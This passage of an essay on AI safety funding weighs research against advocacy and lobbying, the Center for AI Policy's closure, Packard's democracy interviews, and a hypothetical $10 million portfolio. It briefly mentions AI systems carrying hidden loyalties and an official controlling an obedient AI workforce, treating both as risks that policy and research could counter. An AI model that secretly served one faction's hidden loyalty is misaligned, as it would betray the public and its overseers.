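Small grants for new projects have also become harder to find. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million. For journalists, the Tarbell Center offered $1,000 to $20,000 for stories on subjects including AI companies and government and military use of AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). A grant of that size could pay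 for one investigation, but not for a reporter to follow military procurement for several years.

### Researchers, advocates and the Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, used public job titles to estimate that the US had three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance. Green-Lowe counted "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, counted "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy, and divided managers' time according to the staff they supervised. Green-Lowe also examined the staff of five large AI safety funders and found about four people with research backgrounds for every one with advocacy experience.

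These ratios are useful, but they don't show what the right balance would be. Job titles are only a rough guide to what people do, since a policy analyst may spend half the week briefing legislators. A new field might also need many researchers to work out what to ask for. Comparing AI with established fields such as climate policy would help, especially if the comparison covered people's actual tasks.

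The Center for AI Policy tried to provide more advocates. It asked Congress to create a licensing system in which independent auditors would evaluate the most advanced models, and promoted whistleblower protection. It focused mainly on catastrophes from AI in general, but independent audits and protected whistleblowers could also expose a secret loyalty. The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money.

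According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an account by a former staff member, the center's staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional aides over two years and reached over 150 aides through eight briefings. Three congressional offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills, including one change that gave a safety office more powers. The former staff member writes that "we don't really know" whether this work had an impact.

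People familiar with the funders told the staff member that the center closed mainly because of its own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two members of the founding team left early. The staff member acknowledged underestimating these problems at first, but also blamed an excessively high bar for advocacy and grantmakers' preference for research.

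Other groups' funding gives some support to the first explanation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobbies Congress, received $3 million from Coefficient, and Encode received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, so funders were willing to pay for some advocacy. But Americans for Responsible Innovation covers a wide range of AI issues, while the center asked for ambitious legislation and spoke openly about catastrophe. Funders may have objected to the center's message as well as its management. ControlAI is some evidence against that, since it campaigns bluntly on human extinction and has still found enough money to brief more than 250 lawmakers in four countries.

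No major funder seems to have dismissed the center without at least briefly evaluating it, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it more than once. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, other funders had little or no public record of grants to 501(c)(4)s. Founders Pledge did not fund them, the Long-Term Future Fund did not appear to have done so, and Open Philanthropy had published only one such grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

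The staff member estimated that less than 2% of publicly reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Because many grants are private, their 90% confidence interval for the true share of funding was wide, from 1% to 15%. Someone familiar with the field's funding gave them a best guess of 2.5%, which would be $20 million of the field's total of about $800 million a year. That guess is close to the 3.5% in the recount, but this could be a coincidence, since the guess covers 501(c)(4)-style lobbying by the whole field and the recount covers two explicitly labelled grants from one funder.

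### What people in the democracy field told Packard

Funders can also support work that limits AI-enabled power even if they have never used that phrase. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, describe 40 interviews that the Packard Foundation commissioned in summer and autumn 2025. About a quarter of the interviewees worked for funders, including Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Omidyar and Coefficient. The others included researchers, advocates and technologists.

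The interviewees worried about concentrated power, but they mostly saw it as a present problem of markets and public administration. They said six to eight companies dominate access to chips, computing power, data and infrastructure. They also worried about opaque AI decisions on welfare benefits and about AI surveillance in immigration enforcement. The national security concerns in the executive summary include weapons, terrorism and competition between countries, but not a coup by a country's own leaders.

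Some of the remedies that interviewees wanted would still make a coup harder, including strong standards for the AI that governments buy, public information about every government AI system, and clear limits on uses such as police facial recognition. A funder might support all three to prevent discrimination, while Davidson and colleagues would value similar rules for preventing one official from controlling an obedient AI workforce. A count of grants labelled "power concentration" would miss most of the funding for such work.

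Shevin and colleagues reported that funders concerned about nearer-term harms and those concerned about longer-term risks often agree on the need for regulation but do not coordinate well. Their interviewees recommended that both groups start from the solutions they share. They also wanted independent measurement of AI's effects, a common vocabulary and more work on forecasting. Most preferred federal legislation to state laws but thought it unlikely at the time, so a funder might prefer to build institutions and collect evidence until Congress was ready to act.

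Packard chose the interviewees, employs two of the three authors, and funds some of the organisations mentioned. The interviewees included no venture capitalists or supporters of faster AI development, and few people aligned with the Trump administration. The interviews are good evidence of how established foundations and their advisers think, but not of what the wider public or the political right wants.

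The foundations in Humanity AI pay for some advocacy. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on civil liberties through advocacy and engagement with legislators and regulators. These foundations face the same tax on earmarked lobbying as Good Ventures, so the law cannot fully explain a difference between them.

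### Rival explanations

The shortage of money for lobbying, litigation and other exposed work could have several causes besides legal limits, fear of exposure and ties to companies. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Few strong projects | Funders have money they cannot place, and good advocacy proposals quickly get grants | Scores and reasons for rejection for all applications, by kind of work |
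| Funders' research background | Research wins even when advocacy carries no political risk; teams with former advocates fund more advocacy | A team's grants before and after it hires policy specialists |
| Fear that advocacy backfires | Funders reject risky campaigns even when nobody could trace the money | The same donors' anonymous and public grants |
| US democracy work is less neglected | Funders avoid crowded democracy work but support AI projects that nobody else will fund | Whether they step in when another funder leaves |
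| Law, exposure and company ties | Funders reject a project they rate highly when it involves lobbying, a powerful official or their own company | Ratings of proposals that differ only in these features |

#### Few strong projects

Coefficient Giving has behaved like a funder with more money than projects to fund. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* invites people to found new organisations through Project Tailwind, and its grantmakers have published a list of projects they want someone to start. In November 2025 an Open Philanthropy newsletter linked to a similar list by one of its staff, Julian Hazell. Luke Muehlhauser has also described money waiting for strong conservative projects.

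However, earlier funding decisions may have caused the shortage. When *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* appeared, more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them for advocacy. A British advocate with five or six years of lobbying experience and good government contacts commented on the 2026 forum post that they had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. This is only one person's experience, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage of talent. Experienced people may be available but unwilling to found an organisation, which is what funders mostly ask them to do.

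A funder could test this by offering 20 experienced lobbyists and litigators three months' pay to develop proposals. If the proposals were still weak, the likely problem would be a lack of talent. If many were strong but the funder rejected them as too political, its own caution would be a more likely cause of the shortage.

#### Funders' research background

A grantmaker who used to be a researcher can judge a paper more easily than a lobbying campaign, since much of a campaign happens in private and a good bill may fail for unrelated reasons. Green-Lowe argued that the large AI safety funders made this problem worse by evaluating applications informally. Many mainstream foundations publish their criteria and assign points to each one. Without written criteria, a grantmaker may favour familiar work without noticing. Green-Lowe's organisation had failed to raise enough money from these funders,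 but it is easy to check whether a funder has written criteria.

Coefficient's donors have been willing to fund both legal work and a campaign for legislation on housing. Good Ventures gave $600,000 in June 2025 to the Fair Share Housing Center for legal work in New Jersey. Open Philanthropy's newsletter praised a grantee, California YIMBY, for its key role in passing SB 79, a state law that allows more housing near public transport. Tax law treats housing and AI the same way, so it cannot explain why the AI grants in the recount included neither legal work nor a campaign for legislation.

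Differences in staff backgrounds could explain it, but so could political exposure, since a housing campaign may annoy local residents without provoking a president or an AI company. Caleb Watney, who came from policy organisations, joined as head of US AI policy in July 2026, which allows a better test. If advocacy's share of the AI grants rises in 2027, that would support the staff-background explanation. It would not settle the matter, because Coefficient was also gaining new donors and Good Ventures had become more open to right-of-centre policy work.

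#### Fear that advocacy backfires

Poor advocacy can damage its own cause, whereas poor research usually just wastes money. A clumsy campaign could persuade Republicans that AI audits are a Democratic project, or help pass a weak law that legislators then leave alone for decades. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, Congress has averaged less than one full repeal of a law per two-year term. A funder with this concern would reject newcomers and support a few experienced groups that work with both parties. That pattern fits the records of Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy fairly well.

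A donor who expects a campaign to backfire would refuse to fund it at all, whereas one worried about reputation might agree to an anonymous grant. Funders can reduce the risk of backfire without rejecting every campaign, for example by supporting bills that expire unless Congress renews them or by requiring a new group to hire someone who has worked for each party. The staff member also pointed out that AI was already becoming a political issue, so a funder should compare a campaign's risks with those of leaving the debate to others.

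#### Berger's view of democracy work

Berger told Smith that American democracy is less neglected than other causes. That is a good reason not to give another general grant to a large voting rights group, but a weaker reason to avoid work on AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on that problem, so by Berger's standard its neglect should make it attractive.

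Established democracy groups might expand into AI without Coefficient's help, as Humanity AI's grants suggest. But even when many lawyers are challenging a government, there may be nobody preparing a case about a particular AI system. To judge whether a case is neglected, a funder has to ask whether the case would go ahead without its money. The split that Packard's interviewees described makes misjudgments more likely, because AI safety funders may expect democracy foundations to pay for work on government abuse, while those foundations may leave scenarios involving very advanced AI to the safety funders.

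#### Law, exposure and company ties

Many funders seem to avoid advocacy itself, whether the recipient is a charity or a 501(c)(4). In a comment on the 2026 forum post, one donor wrote that nearly all the advocacy charities they knew of were short of money too. If tax law were the main barrier, those charities should have much less trouble raising money than 501(c)(4)s. Company ties cannot explain everything either, since Jaan Tallinn's fund supported the Center for AI Policy even though he owns shares in Anthropic.

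The most informative test would be an experiment in which each grantmaker judged a set of realistic proposals with the same budget, team experience and expected benefit. The proposals would differ in whether the group planned to publish a study, lobby or sue, whether it would challenge a company or the federal government, and whether the donor could stay anonymous. A grantmaker who rejected lobbying only when the donor could not stay anonymous would probably be concerned about exposure. One who rejected it even when the donor could stay anonymous might doubt its value or fear that it would backfire.

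Grantmakers may take more risks in an experiment than with real money, so they should also score every real application separately for expected benefit and for political or reputational risk. Funders could publish the totals without naming applicants. This would also test whether strong projects are scarce, by showing how many proposals with high scores for expected benefit the funders had rejected.

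### A $10 million portfolio

The following example shows how the constraints could change a donor's choices. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The donor has $10 million for one year and, on merit alone, would divide it as in the first column of the table. The amounts are illustrative and do not come from any estimate of effectiveness.
2. The money is already in a US private foundation whose founder holds shares in an AI company.
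3. When a constraint blocks spending, the foundation divides that money equally between research on hidden loyalties and policy research.
4. The law prevents any spending on candidates. The foundation gives its $1.6 million lobbying budget to charities as general support, and they choose to spend $1 million of it on lobbying. They divide the rest between the two kinds of research. Foreign governments block half of the money for activists abroad.
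5. A cautious foundation also forbids grantees to lobby with its money and refuses to fund lawsuits against governments, which make up 80% of its litigation budget.
6. Because of the founder's company ties, the foundation also halves whatever remains for checks inside companies, litigation, journalism and whistleblower support.

Five charities with annual budgets of $3 million each could legally spend up to a combined $1.5 million a year on lobbying, so the fourth assumption is realistic if they have not already used most of their allowances.

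| Work ($ million) | Merit only | After the law | After caution | After company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on hidden loyalties | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Checks inside companies | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Policy research | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Lobbying | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Litigation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Journalism | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Whistleblower support | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
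| Candidates | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activists abroad | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Funding for the two kinds of research rises from $3.4 million to $8.2 million. The law shifts $1.6 million into them, caution about political exposure shifts another $1.8 million, and company ties shift $1.4 million. The last two figures depend on which factor the foundation considers first, because both reduce litigation funding. If it considered company ties before political exposure, the ties would shift $1.8 million and caution $1.4 million, and the final portfolio would be the same.

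The extra research money may also do less good than the table suggests. A laboratory that can use $1.8 million well may not have enough qualified staff to use $4.2 million. Policy researchers would have $4 million to design audit rules but nobody to take them to a legislature.

The foundation's simplest improvement would be to drop its ban on using its money for lobbying. With no other change, its grantees could spend $1 million on lobbying, and the research total would fall to $7.2 million. If the foundation also agreed to consider lawsuits against governments, litigation funding would rise from $100,000 to $500,000, but company ties would still block another $500,000.

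The donor could have avoided most of the legal losses by keeping $2.2 million out of the foundation from the start and spending it personally on lobbying and elections. With a deduction worth 35 cents on the dollar, they would have given up about $770,000 in tax relief. Most of the election money would have had to go to a super PAC, because the law caps gifts to candidates.

Another donor, with no constraints, might put $8.2 million into research because they thought it the best use of the money. Their published grants could be identical to the constrained foundation's. It would help distinguish the two to offer each an extra $1 million that they could spend only on lobbying, anonymously and through an organisation they did not control. The constrained donor would probably accept, while the donor who believed in research might see little point.
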